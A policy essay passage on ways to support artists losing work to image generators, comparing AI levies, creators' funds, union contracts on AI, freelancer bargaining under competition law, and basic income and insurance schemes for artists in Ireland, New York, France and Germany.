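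Such a fund could pay for new work. At £350 a day, £45 million would buy about 128,000 days of illustration, enough to give nearly 13,000 artists ten days each. A hospital or a school might get a mural, and the graduate might get his first commission, which none of the £500 payments would give him.

Public lending right pays individuals directly, and illustrators can qualify. Britain's scheme caps a creator's payment at £6,600 a year, and most recipients get less than £500. Suppose library users borrow the illustrator's picture book 5,000 times in a year and the rate is 12p a loan. She and the writer would split the £600 equally, getting £300 each. She would probably get nothing for a novel with her fox on the cover, because the scheme generally requires a contributor to be named on the title page or to earn royalties from the book.

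Lending right therefore follows the first sharing rule, under which money goes to people whose past work the public still uses. If an AI fund copied it closely, the graduate would get nothing. The cap is worth copying, though, because in a fund that paid by popularity, a limit of £6,600 would stop a few famous artists from taking most of the money.

### Giving up the right to refuse

Many creators, including the signatories of ARIA's open letter, don't want a fund at any price. AI companies had reportedly offered annual payments into a creators' fund, and tens of billions of dollars in data-centre investment, in exchange for an exemption from Australian copyright. Startup Daily says the rightsholders' bodies refused and told the companies to negotiate directly with content owners.

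The signatories objected partly because companies could close a voluntary fund. A statutory fund would avoid that problem, because artists would have a legal claim to the money. One of the executives who called for direct negotiation works for News Corp, whose deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. No developer is going to offer a freelance illustrator anything like that, so she would give up much less than News Corp if both lost the right to refuse.

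She would still lose the ability to keep a picture out of a generator merely because she hated the idea. Under Open Future's plan, she could protect pictures by putting them behind a paywall or another access control. That would be fine for the drawings she made for her dying father, but it would work poorly for her portfolio, which art directors need to see before they can hire her.

Contributors to stock libraries could also lose the ability to threaten to withdraw their pictures from training. In the model by Luo and colleagues, that threat protects their sales.

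### Choosing the rate

A levy's rate would depend on politics. Artists would lobby to raise it, and AI companies, which have more money, would lobby to lower it. Geiger wants an independent body to supervise the amount. That would help, though governments would still appoint its members and could change its powers.

The effect of a levy's rate also depends on which revenue the law applies it to. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* criticises a European proposal for a flat fee of 5% to 7% of global revenue because it didn't specify whose revenue, or from which activities. Suppose a company earns £10 billion worldwide, including £500 million in Britain. A 5% levy would cost it £25 million if charged on British revenue, but £500 million, equal to all its British revenue, if charged on worldwide revenue. If twenty countries each charged 5% of worldwide revenue, together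 they would take all of it.

Most people who generate pictures don't pay separately for them. A £20 monthly subscription may also cover letters, computer code and homework help. If a tenth of its value came from pictures, a 5% levy for visual artists would raise 10p a month from each subscriber. A publisher might also download an open model and run it on its own computer, leaving no sale to charge. Lawmakers could reach that publisher by charging businesses that use AI to replace commissioned work, but somebody would have to check how each business made its pictures.

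Like licence fees, a modest levy would add too little to the price of a generated picture to persuade many clients to hire people again. Drexl's plan for journalism is more promising in one respect: citizens would pay a separate contribution and vote each year on which press publishers should receive the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to devote a minimum share of its spending to paying journalists. A fund for book publishers could similarly require them to spend a minimum amount on human illustration. That would bring back some commissions, at least among publishers that wanted the subsidy.

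### What a country owes foreign artists

Copyright treaties limit what governments can take from artists in other countries. The *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), from IMPF, an international body of independent music publishers, argues that a scheme paying only Australians would fail the *three-step test*. That test allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The letter says the scheme would also breach *national treatment*, the duty to protect foreign authors as well as a country's own.

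Geiger argues that paying authors helps an exception pass the three-step test, because the normal exploitation of a work can include payment for uses the author can't prevent. That seems a reasonable defence of a scheme that pays everyone whose work it uses, but it doesn't support one that takes pictures from around the world and pays only local artists.

Good Ancestors can answer that its fund is separate from copyright. Many countries keep public lending right outside copyright so that they can limit it to their own residents or citizens. The permit is harder to defend, because it would affect foreign creators' copyright even if the money came from a separate fund. A company could copy a British illustrator's picture of a fox in Australia, but only Australian rightsholders would be entitled to opt out.

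A scheme that treated British and foreign artists equally would send much of its money abroad. If British artists had made one in ten of the pictures in the training data, they would receive £4.5 million of the £45 million. They could expect payments in return only from countries with similar schemes, and the United States has none. Senftleben's levy may allow a country to keep more of the proceeds, because it is charged on AI services sold there and not on copying. But he proposes putting it in copyright law, and lawyers for foreign artists would surely argue that national treatment applies.

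Elena Izyumenko examined two of these remedies in her October 2026 paper: a general AI levy for culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator. Rijo reports that she found a weakness in each, and the arithmetic here supports this. A cultural levy can raise enough to commission new work, but it may never reach the people whose pictures trained the generator, even though theirs are the interests that Article 15(1)(c) protects. A right for each creator does reach them, but with perhaps £15, which seems unlikely to help anyone towards the adequate standard of living that the UN committee had in mind.

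Combining payments for past pictures with payments to current artists would be an improvement. If each received half of the £45 million, the illustrator would get £257.50. But every pound paid for past pictures would leave one less for artists who need work now.

### How the four artists would fare

The freelance illustrator would earn more from a levy that pays working artists than from any scheme that bases payment on her 300 pictures. She would get £500, roughly a day and a half's pay, instead of £15. A larger levy could cover a meaningful part of her losses, though she would have to accept that developers could train on whatever she showed the public. A fund that paid for new illustration would give her more satisfaction and perhaps more clients.

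Geiger's scheme and MEAA's right are both meant for creators, not for the companies that bought or commissioned their work, so the concept artist could for the first time be paid for drawings he doesn't own. Much depends on the drafting. Under the American work-made-for-hire rule, his studio is legally the author of his drawings, so a law that paid "authors" without defining the term would pay the studio. Even a well-drafted law would give him £150 under the first rule, which hardly matters to someone earning $102,030 a year but might matter more if the studio laid him off.

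The stock photographer would get £300 for her 6,000 pictures or £500 as a working artist. She is the only one of the four for whom the two rules give similar results. Either payment would replace a good part of her download income if customers switched to generated pictures.

The graduate gets nothing from Geiger's payment, MEAA's right or a fund that copies public lending right, because all three require that somebody has already used his work. He could get money from Senftleben's levy, or from a new public fund if its rules included beginners. A payment of £500 could buy him a drawing tablet, but he would still need a client unless the fund commissioned him itself.

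## Collective bargaining over AI

The concept artist's studio can train a model on his drawings or license them to someone else, and copyright gives him no say in either. He can refuse to draw, but he'll lose his job if he does so alone. The studio can't finish its game if all its artists refuse together. Unions use the threat of a joint refusal to negotiate *collective agreements*, contracts that set terms for everyone doing a particular kind of work, whoever owns the results.

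A threat to strike gives artists more leverage than a refusal to license old pictures. A developer with two billion pictures loses little without 300 of them, but a studio with a release date can't easily replace sixty artists. This leverage shrinks as generators improve, because a studio that needs fewer artists has less to fear from a strike.

### What a union contract can control

A contract can restrict how the employer uses AI, or require the employer to announce and discuss its plans. It can also set minimum pay and staff numbers, and require the employer to compensate people whose tasks AI takes over.

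Minimum pay can backfire without minimum staffing. Suppose a game studio employs ten artists at $100,000 each and their union wins a 10% rise. The studio now saves $110,000 instead of $100,000 for each artist it replaces with a generator, so replacement is more attractive. If the contract also requires at least eight artists on every game, the studio can replace only two. American television writers have a similar rule, which requires studios to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production on some series. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the rule extends to more pay-TV and streaming series from January 2027.

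A contract can also give workers some of the income from work they don't own. Writers receive *residuals*, further payments when a studio reuses their scripts. For a one-hour episode of a big-budget Netflix series, these now total $89,370 over three years, although the studio owns the copyright.

### Copyright as labour policy

Legal scholars usually justify copyright on the grounds that it encourages people to create new works. In *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, Tang (2025) argues that copyright, like labour law, also divides money and power between creative workers and their employers, and that employers have often gained at the workers' expense.

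Tang describes four ways in which this happens. First, courts reward firms for organising creative work. Jack Kirby drew some of the most famous characters in American comics for Marvel, and in 2013 an appeals court held that Marvel owned his work because the company had prompted and supervised the work and taken the financial risk. The judges accepted that the arrangement had underpaid him. Second, statutes assign ownership to employers. America's first copyright act, in 1790, protected only authors, but the 1909 act let an employer count as the author. Third, firms can use intellectual property to keep staff from leaving. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so employers there sue departing staff over trade secrets instead. Fourth, copyright creates jobs, because a studio that wants to own a script needs a person to write it.

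For this reason, Tang doesn't think either more or less copyright is always better for workers. Tang defends denying copyright to purely AI-generated work because the rule favours workers over firms, not because creativity is uniquely human. The big film studios' association took the firms' side when it told the U.S. Copyright Office that studios should be able to own work made by prompting.

The argument is persuasive about who gains from work made for hire, but abolishing that doctrine might change little. Tang notes that employers routinely make staff sign over their rights even where the law already gives those rights to the employer. If the concept artist owned his drawings by default, his studio would ask him to assign them on his first day, and he could hardly refuse. A union could refuse on everyone's behalf. The Writers Guild has done something like this with *separated rights*,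 which let writers keep the rights to some uses of their stories when the studio owns the script. One television writer, who depended on his union for any rights he could keep, nevertheless told Tang that copyright was irrelevant to his work because the studio owned everything.

### The writers and the actors

AI was a central issue when Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023. The writers' agreement required studios to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer and barred them from forcing writers to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. It did not ban training AI on scripts but, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), let the union challenge such training, so that dispute remained unresolved.

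The successor agreement, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps those protections. A studio must now notify the Writers Guild of America in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial generator. The union can ask to discuss the deal, including any payment to writers, but it can't veto the licence, and the contract sets no fee. A contract can improve the terms of writing jobs, but it can't make studios commission more series. The union reports that its health fund has been under strain, partly because the industry has shrunk and offers fewer jobs.

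Actors won a right to consent to most *digital replicas*, AI copies of their own face or voice. For *synthetics*, AI characters that look human but resemble no particular person, the 2023 contract required only notice and bargaining. In the 2026 talks the union was expected to demand that a studio using a synthetic pay a human actor's fee into a compensation fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it.

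A payment of £1,750 to an illustrators' fund for each generated book cover would have removed most of a publisher's saving, leaving it little reason to choose AI over an illustrator.

The actors settled for less certain terms. Studios agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). TheWrap found that the contract doesn't define the phrase. Members ratified the agreement in June with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026).

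If a studio breaks the rule, an arbitrator can award more than the actor would have earned. If awards were limited to lost earnings, a studio that wrongly replaced an actor on a $10,000 job would risk paying only $10,000, and nothing if the union failed to notice. The union's chief negotiator thinks uncertainty about the award will itself deter studios. He may be right, but there is little evidence either way, because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the big studios when they signed.

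Another clause bars a studio from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, the studio could replace striking actors with their replicas. The clause on AI training is much weaker, and it requires nothing of a studio that trains its own model. A studio that sells performances to an unaffiliated company to train a publicly available system must notify the union and discuss the deal if asked.

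### The animators

The Animation Guild's contracts are the most relevant to visual artists. The guild represents about 5,000 people (Kay, 2024, *Hollywood's Animation Guild, AMPTP reach tentative deal*). Its members include storyboard artists and character designers, whose work is similar to that of concept artists.

The guild's main agreement with the Hollywood studios runs until July 2027, according to The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages*. The agreement doesn't let artists opt out of using generative AI or stop their work from being used to train it, as the trade report *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* notes. Some prominent members objected, but Bleeding Cool's *The Animation Guild (TAG) Members Vote to Ratify New 3-Year AMPTP Deal* reports that 76.1% of those who voted approved it.

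The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2026), a separate contract with Sony Pictures Animation, allows Sony to require artists to use AI. Sony must warn them in writing if they may have to use a generative system. Artists can ask to discuss the requirement and suggest alternatives if the production schedule allows. They keep their union pay and screen credit when they use AI, and Sony must generally cover their legal costs if somebody sues over the result.

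Under the contract's two outright bans, Sony can't make an artist hand over her prompts in a way that displaces a colleague, and it can't scan her face or voice without consent. The contract's AI article has no similar protection for her drawings. If Sony breaks any of its AI promises, an arbitrator can award money but can't restrict the AI.

When new technology permanently displaces an artist, Sony must try to retrain her if she qualifies for another available job. Otherwise it owes her *displacement pay*. This ranges from one week's wages for an artist with one or two qualifying years to 19 weeks' wages for one with 29 or more. At the concept artist's salary, an artist with six qualifying years would get about $5,900, which is three weeks' pay. She gets no displacement pay if she accepts another job at Sony, even one that pays less.

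Artists may also struggle to prove that AI displaced them. The contract guarantees weekly staff no more than a week's work unless Sony agrees otherwise in writing. If Sony lets ten artists go when a film ends and hires six for the next one, it can blame a smaller budget.

| | What the studio may not do | What it must announce or discuss | What it must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writers, 2026** | Force writers to use AI | Licences to train AI on scripts | Minimum fees and residuals, but no set fee for training |
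| **Actors, 2026** | Use most digital replicas without consent | Synthetics and licences to train AI on performances | Damages if it misuses synthetics |
| **Animators at Sony** | Scan artists without consent, or use their prompts to displace colleagues | Required use of AI, and major new AI systems | One to 19 weeks' wages to some displaced artists |

Animators probably got less than actors because they have less bargaining power. Audiences know the actors, whereas studios can send much of the drawing abroad. Even in cartoons, the artists and voice actors bargain separately. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, ratified its own television animation contracts in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

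Union coverage is spreading, though. Lang (2026) reports in *DreamWorks Remote Workers Ratify First TAG Contract* that DreamWorks' remote workers won the same wages and benefits as their colleagues in their first guild contract. This also helps artists in the studio, because DreamWorks can no longer save on wages by giving their work to remote staff. Lang (2026) also reports in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* that visual-effects workers at Apple Studios have a first contract with minimum wages and AI protections.

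### The musicians who stopped making records

American musicians tried a much bolder strategy in the 1940s. Radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where live bands might once have played, and musicians had made those records. Cinemas had already dismissed some 20,000 musicians when talking pictures brought recorded sound. Copyright did not help because federal law did not yet protect recordings. In 1940 an appeals court held that the bandleader Paul Whiteman could not stop a radio station from playing records it had bought.

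The American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, told its members to stop recording from 1 August 1942. The record companies had expected this and stockpiled new songs. They also reissued old ones, including a 1939 Frank Sinatra recording that became a hit in 1943. And they recorded singers, most of whom weren't in the union, with choirs instead of bands.

These substitutes could not last. Decca settled in September 1943 and went back to making records with musicians. Petrillo refused to end the strike, even after the government ordered the strikers back to work and President Roosevelt appealed to him. In November 1944, RCA Victor and Columbia, which were losing ground to Decca, gave in.

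The companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and five cents for each record they sold, depending on its price. A 35-cent record that sold a million copies would raise $2,500. The union put the money into a fund that hired musicians to play free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. Musicians could benefit even if they had never made a record. By the end of 1947 the companies had paid in roughly $4.5 million. The union had more than 200,000 members, so equal shares would have come to little more than $20 each.

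In June 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which barred employers from paying into most funds that a union controlled. The act allowed jointly run funds for an employer's own workers, but most of these musicians had never worked for a record company. Petrillo called a second recording ban in January 1948. The ban ended that December with the creation of the Music Performance Trust Fund, which was run by an independent trustee and could also hire musicians from outside the union.

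Displaced players got occasional paid work at concerts that were free to the public, but they didn't get their steady jobs back, and radio stations went on replacing orchestras with records. The fund also divided musicians. In the 1950s Petrillo redirected to it money that Los Angeles recording musicians had expected to receive themselves. They sued, and some left to form a rival union in 1958. From 1964 the companies split their payments between the trust fund and a second fund for the musicians who had played on the records.

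Concept artists might find a strike harder to win than the musicians did. Record companies eventually ran out of new music, but a studio with a model trained on its artists' drawings can keep generating new pictures during a strike. The recording ban may also have helped singers replace bands as the main stars of popular music. A long artists' strike could similarly teach studios to manage with fewer artists.

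### When freelancers agree on a price

Most illustrators can't strike in this way because they have no common employer. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 38% of the visual artists worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% belonged to a union. The law generally treats a self-employed illustrator as a business. If fifty illustrators agreed not to paint a cover for less than £1,000, a competition authority could treat the agreement as price-fixing. An agreement to boycott publishers that use generated covers could also breach competition law.

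American antitrust law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but it is less settled for freelancers. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the musicians' union set minimum prices for self-employed bandleaders, because their prices affected the wages of other musicians. But in 1990 it ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that self-employed jockeys in Puerto Rico could together refuse to race until they were paid more, since they were selling their labour and not a product.

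The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main federal antitrust enforcers, took a similar view of independent contractors in January 2025, though its statement doesn't bind the courts. Illustrators could argue that they, too, sell labour. A publisher would answer that it buys a licence to a picture, which looks more like a product. Few illustrators could afford to test the question in court.

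The European Commission's guidelines of September 2022 cover self-employed people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. Some of them count as comparable to employees and can bargain collectively without breaking the competition rules. This group includes people who earn at least half their income from one client, work alongside a client's employees, or find their work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also says it will not act against collective agreements between other solo self-employed people and a much stronger client, one with at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million. It makes a similar promise to authors who bargain under the EU's copyright directive.

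An illustrator in Lyon with dozens of clients could therefore join others in negotiating with a large publisher, though not with a café. The guidelines don't protect freelancers who agree prices among themselves without negotiating with anyone else. They also don't bind national courts or force a publisher to negotiate.

Competition law can also protect creators from powerful buyers. Tang points to the court decision that stopped Penguin Random House from buying its competitor Simon & Schuster because the merged company would have paid lower advances to top-selling authors. It seems inconsistent for the law to recognise that large buyers can push down creators' pay but punish most freelancers for bargaining together. Governments can fix this without changing copyright, as Ireland did in 2017 for freelance journalists, session musicians and voice-over actors, though not for illustrators.

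A right to bargain would still not protect illustrators from publishers that preferred a generator. If illustrators won a minimum fee of £2,000 a cover, some publishers would generate more of their covers. Illustrators would do better to seek a guaranteed amount of work as well, such as a publisher's promise to commission people for at least 80 of its 100 covers each year. The publisher might agree if its authors supported the illustrators.

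### What the four artists could negotiate

The freelance illustrator lives in Britain, which has left the EU and has no equivalent of the Commission's guidelines. She can use a model contract that forbids AI training, and her association can publish surveys of what illustrators charge. But if she and her competitors agree on a minimum fee, they take a legal risk, and publishers can still avoid paying the fee by using AI.

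The concept artist has the most to gain if his studio has a union. Most American game studios aren't unionized, though artists on *World of Warcraft* were among the staff who voted to unionize in 2024. A contract like Sony's would give him notice, some retraining or a few weeks' pay. A minimum number of artists on each game would be worth far more to him but would cost the studio more.

Stock photographers have no employer and compete with contributors all over the world. To pressure Adobe or Shutterstock, thousands of them would have to withdraw their pictures together, and a competition authority might treat that as an illegal boycott.

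A union can do little for the graduate until somebody hires him. Sony's contract lets the guild raise AI's effect on entry-level hiring at its regular meetings with the company, but it doesn't require Sony to hire any beginners. A fund like the musicians' could help him sooner, because it could hire him even though he has never sold a picture.

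## Income support for artists and for displaced workers in general

The American musicians' fund could hire players who had never made a record, but union members had to stop recording for two years to secure the fund. A government can pay artists without a strike, regardless of whether anyone has used their work. Ireland began doing so in 2022 in an experiment that included a control group.

### Ireland's trial

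The pilot of Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts ran from August 2022 to February 2026. The government picked 2,000 people at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and paid each of them €325 a week, or €16,900 a year, before tax (Baker, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*, 2026). About 1,000 other applicants formed a control group, who answered the same surveys as the recipients and got two weeks' payment a year for their time (Irish government, *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme*, 2022). Nobody judged the applicants' art, and recipients only had to answer the surveys. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the payments are the most likely cause of any large difference that later appeared between the groups.

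After two years, recipients of Ireland's pilot basic income for artists were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*. Basic Income Today's *Ireland publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts Pilot* reports that they rated their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10, against 6 in the control group, and that 31% could live on arts work alone, against 22%. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to have felt anxious.

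The effect on earnings is less certain. Recipients earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work, and drew €100 less in welfare payments, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. Sanders and Piggott (2026) calculate in *What happens when you give artists free money?* that this amounts to a gain of about €120 a month on top of the payment itself. But the department's yearly totals imply a smaller gain from work, with €21.8 million in extra income from art over three years and €19.2 million in lost income from other work. Shared among 2,000 people, the net gain is about €36 a month, compared with about €220 from the monthly figures. The two sets of figures may treat tax differently. In both, the extra earnings are small compared with the roughly €1,400 that the government paid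 each artist every month.

The payment had no influence on the price of commissions, a result that matters a good deal for commercial artists. Recipients don't seem to have accepted lower fees, as critics of such schemes might expect, which would have passed the subsidy on to clients. Nor do they seem to have held out for higher fees, as supporters might expect. However, 2,000 people may be too few to affect market prices, and a payment to every artist in the country might change them.

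### What the €1.39 consists of

The Irish government says that society got back €1.39 for every €1 of public money. The benefits come to about €100 million, and the cost comes to about €72 million after subtracting extra tax revenue and welfare savings. Almost €80 million of the benefits is the estimated value of recipients' improved wellbeing, roughly €13,300 per person a year. Another €16.9 million is the value audiences place on the additional art. If the wellbeing estimate is left out, society got back about 28 cents for every €1.

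Wellbeing should count, because making people less anxious is a good use of public money. But a cleaner or a laid-off translator would presumably also be happier with another €16,900 a year, and the trial compared artists only with other artists. Its results are therefore strong evidence for giving money to people who are short of it, but much weaker evidence for choosing artists over others. Only the audiences' share and the small gain in earnings depend on recipients making art.

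### A permanent scheme with temporary recipients

The Irish government has since made the programme permanent. Under its *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*, 2,000 people chosen by lottery again receive €325 a week for three years in any six. An artist who wins a place now can't apply for the round that starts in 2030 and must wait until the next one in 2034. The payments shrink over three months at the end, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Minister O'Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. This timetable suits an artist who needs a few years to finish a novel or build a reputation, but it works less well for an illustrator whose clients have switched to AI, because they probably won't have come back by 2029.

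More than 10,000 people applied to Ireland's basic income scheme for artists. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that only 780 people had heard by mid-October that they were eligible for the scheme, which was announced in February. By early December 2026, the government had selected 1,247 applicants and rejected 150 of the 166 appeals from people it had ruled ineligible. Some artists will wait until 2027 for their money, according to *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026).

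The delays come partly from checking who is an artist. Most applicants need three proofs of professional practice, such as an Arts Council grant, a published credit or a letter from an agent. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) excludes portfolios and invoices, although invoices are what freelance illustrators have most of. They can submit contracts or a tax return instead. The scheme disqualifies applicants who use AI to fill in the form.

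Rushton (2024), in *How should we evaluate guaranteed income for artists?*, recalls a former boss in the Canadian civil service who asked of every proposal what problem it was meant to solve. Ireland's scheme is meant to address the unstable income of people who make art, and a lottery is a fair way to ration that help. It would be an odd response to AI, because it tests neither means nor losses, so a poet whose income AI hasn't touched has the same chance of being chosen as an illustrator who has lost every client. Paying all 10,000 applicants would remove the luck but would cost €169 million a year before tax.

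### New York: more hours, no more customers

Creatives Rebuild New York, a shorter American scheme funded by charitable foundations, supported a larger group of artists. Starting in 2022, it gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. Applicants had to earn less than the cost of living in their part of the state. The organisers then chose recipients by lottery, with extra entries for people from disadvantaged groups.

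Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, compared recipients with applicants who did not receive the payments. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work. Their earnings from other work fell by about $3,700 a year, and their earnings from art did not measurably rise. Their total earnings fell by an estimated $11,600, nearly as much as the $12,000 a year they received, but artists' incomes vary so much that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about $32,000 to a rise of about $9,000. The comparison also relies on statistical weights to make up for the control group's low survey response rate, which was 23%, compared with 56% for recipients.

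These results fit a model by the economist David Throsby, in which artists prefer making art to other work even when it pays less. An artist does as much art as she can afford to. In a simplified version with a 40-hour week, her budget is

*w*ₐ*L*ₐ + *w*ₙ(40 − *L*ₐ) + *V* = *S*

Here *w*ₐ is her hourly pay for art, *w*ₙ is her hourly pay for other work, *L*ₐ is the number of hours she spends on art, *V* is income she doesn't work for, and *S* is what she needs to live on. Suppose she needs £480 a week and can earn £10 an hour from art or £15 in a café. With no other income, she can spend 24 hours a week on art and still meet her needs. If competition from AI halves her pay for art, she can spend only 12. A payment of £120 a week brings her back to 24 hours, though clients now pay her £120 for those hours instead of £240. If she had no clients, the payment would still let her spend 16 hours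 a week on unpaid art.

Guaranteed income protects making art much better than it protects selling it. In *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*, Woronkowicz and Noonan describe the result as artists gaining more control over their time rather than more income. They introduce their findings with a photographer who loses advertising commissions to Midjourney. She might not have qualified for the programme, which accepted designers but excluded purely commercial work such as wedding photography. In their longer study, they warn against applying the results to artists who earn more or depend more on commercial clients.

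Such schemes may miss the people whom AI displaces. *Who Gets Counted as an Artist?* (Woronkowicz, Noonan and Malone) compared New York's applicants with the artists in federal labour statistics. The artists in the statistics more often worked in design, publishing and other commercial fields, while the applicants included more people from performance, craft and community projects. Image generators compete mainly with the artists in commercial fields. Ireland's pilot accepted illustrators and animators, but it excluded advertising photographers and designers of books, websites and products unless they also had a separate artistic practice.

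### France and Germany: insurance for irregular work

France insures people who work in film and the performing arts against gaps between jobs, which it treats as a normal part of the work. An actor, musician or camera operator who has worked 507 hours within twelve months, about ten hours a week, can claim unemployment benefit between engagements. Ordinary unemployment insurance would exclude many of them because their contracts are short. Employers and workers in these industries pay higher contributions, and the general insurance fund covers the rest of the cost.

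Illustrators, graphic designers and photographers are outside this system. French law classes them as *artistes-auteurs*, who have health insurance and pensions but no unemployment insurance, though some legislators have proposed giving them a similar benefit. An animator hired by a studio for one film at a time can qualify as a film worker. But the rules suit people who have gaps between jobs better than people whose jobs are disappearing. If AI cut the animator's work from 600 hours a year to 450, she would lose a quarter of her wages and no longer qualify for the benefit.

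Germany's social insurance for artists covers health, long-term care and pensions, but not loss of work. Since 1983, self-employed artists and writers have paid only half the cost of this insurance, much as employees do. Companies that commission creative work pay another 30% through a levy, and the federal government pays the remaining 20%. Commercial artists such as illustrators, web designers and advertising photographers qualify if they normally earn more than €3,900 a year from their work, though beginners are exempt from this minimum for their first three years.

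The levy slightly discourages companies from hiring illustrators now that they can generate pictures instead. In 2026 it is 4.9% of what a company pays freelance creators. A publisher that pays an illustrator €2,000 for a cover owes another €98, but one that generates the cover owes nothing. If commissions fall, the levy also raises less money, and the government must either put in more itself or charge a higher rate on the remaining commissions. The government could solve both problems by extending the levy to what companies spend on generated pictures, which would make it resemble Senftleben's levy on AI services.

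| | What artists get | Main conditions | Commercial artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ireland** | €325 a week for three years | Proof of professional practice, then a lottery | Illustrators can qualify; the pilot excluded advertising photographers and many designers |
| **New York** | $1,000 a month for 18 months | Artistic practice and low income, then a weighted lottery | Designers qualified, but not for purely commercial work |
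| **France** | Unemployment benefit between jobs | 507 hours' work in twelve months | Some animation staff qualify; illustrators and photographers don't |
| **Germany** | Health, care and pension insurance at half the cost | Self-employed creative work, usually earning over €3,900 a year | Illustrators, designers and advertising photographers qualify |

### Support for anyone who loses work

A government that helps every displaced worker doesn't have to decide who is an artist, or whether artists deserve more than translators. The longest test of this approach is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the US federal government introduced in 1962 for people who had lost their jobs because of imports, and later extended to those whose employer had moved production abroad. It paid for retraining and gave workers an income while they studied. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and since then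 no new groups of workers have been able to join.

For a long time the evidence on retraining was discouraging. A government-funded evaluation in 2012 found that participants still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar laid-off workers who didn't take part. But people who sign up for retraining may have the worst prospects, and four years is a short time to recover the wages lost while studying. The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided the first problem by using differences between the officials who decided whether imports had caused each group's layoffs. Some officials were stricter than others, so workers with similar cases got different decisions by luck. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

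Most of these people came from factories, and many could move into work that imports didn't threaten. An illustrator's options for retraining are less obvious. Web design and copywriting would once have been natural choices, but AI now competes with people in both.

*Wage insurance* pays displaced workers who take a worse-paid job part of the difference in wages. Under the trade programme, workers aged 50 or over who took a new job paying less than $50,000 could get half of the fall in their wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned roughly a quarter more over four years. The extra tax they paid and the unemployment benefit they no longer needed covered the programme's cost. I know of no arts scheme that has done as well for the public finances.

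Both kinds of help were for employees. A freelancer has no employer to name in an application and no layoff to show when her loss began. Lawmakers could instead insure her against a fall in her taxable income. If an illustrator had averaged £20,000 a year over five years and now made £16,000, the scheme might pay her half the difference, £2,000. She wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the fall, so she wouldn't need the expert that Gans's compensation scheme would require. But a tax office can't tell whether a freelancer has lost clients or decided to work less.

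Britain could help its freelancers more simply by relaxing a rule in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Self-employed people can claim it, but after their first year in business officials usually treat them as earning at least the minimum wage for a 35-hour week, or about £23,000 a year before tax. An illustrator earning £12,500, the median CREATe found among British visual artists, therefore loses benefit because of income she doesn't have. The government suspended this rule during the pandemic and could do so again for people in trades affected by AI.

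### Asking AI companies to pay

Several recent proposals would make AI companies pay for help of this kind. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the government tax perhaps 3% of the revenue companies earn whenever somebody uses a model, and redistribute the money. That September the American senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by leading AI companies, that would invest in retraining, among other things. In October Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to consider, including a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for people displaced by AI.

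A general tax would raise much more than a levy on image services because it would cover all AI companies, including those that sell AI for writing and programming, but the money would have to support many more people. If AI companies' revenue in Britain were £10 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise £300 million. Divided among 90,000 artists, that would be £3,333 each, which is more than £2,500, the lower end of a typical illustrator's yearly loss. Divided among 500,000 displaced workers of every kind, it would be £600 each. Artists would therefore gain more from a fund of their own, if they could persuade everyone else to accept it.

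Voters may not support such payments for long. King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help* attributes the scheme's popularity partly to its origins in the pandemic, when people in lockdown valued the arts more than usual and had seen the government pay others who couldn't work. In Finland, which tried a basic income in 2017 and 2018, support dropped sharply when pollsters told people how much taxes would have to rise. An illustrator keeps her copyright when the government changes, but she can't count on keeping a payment that ministers must fund every year.

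### What else goes when a trade disappears

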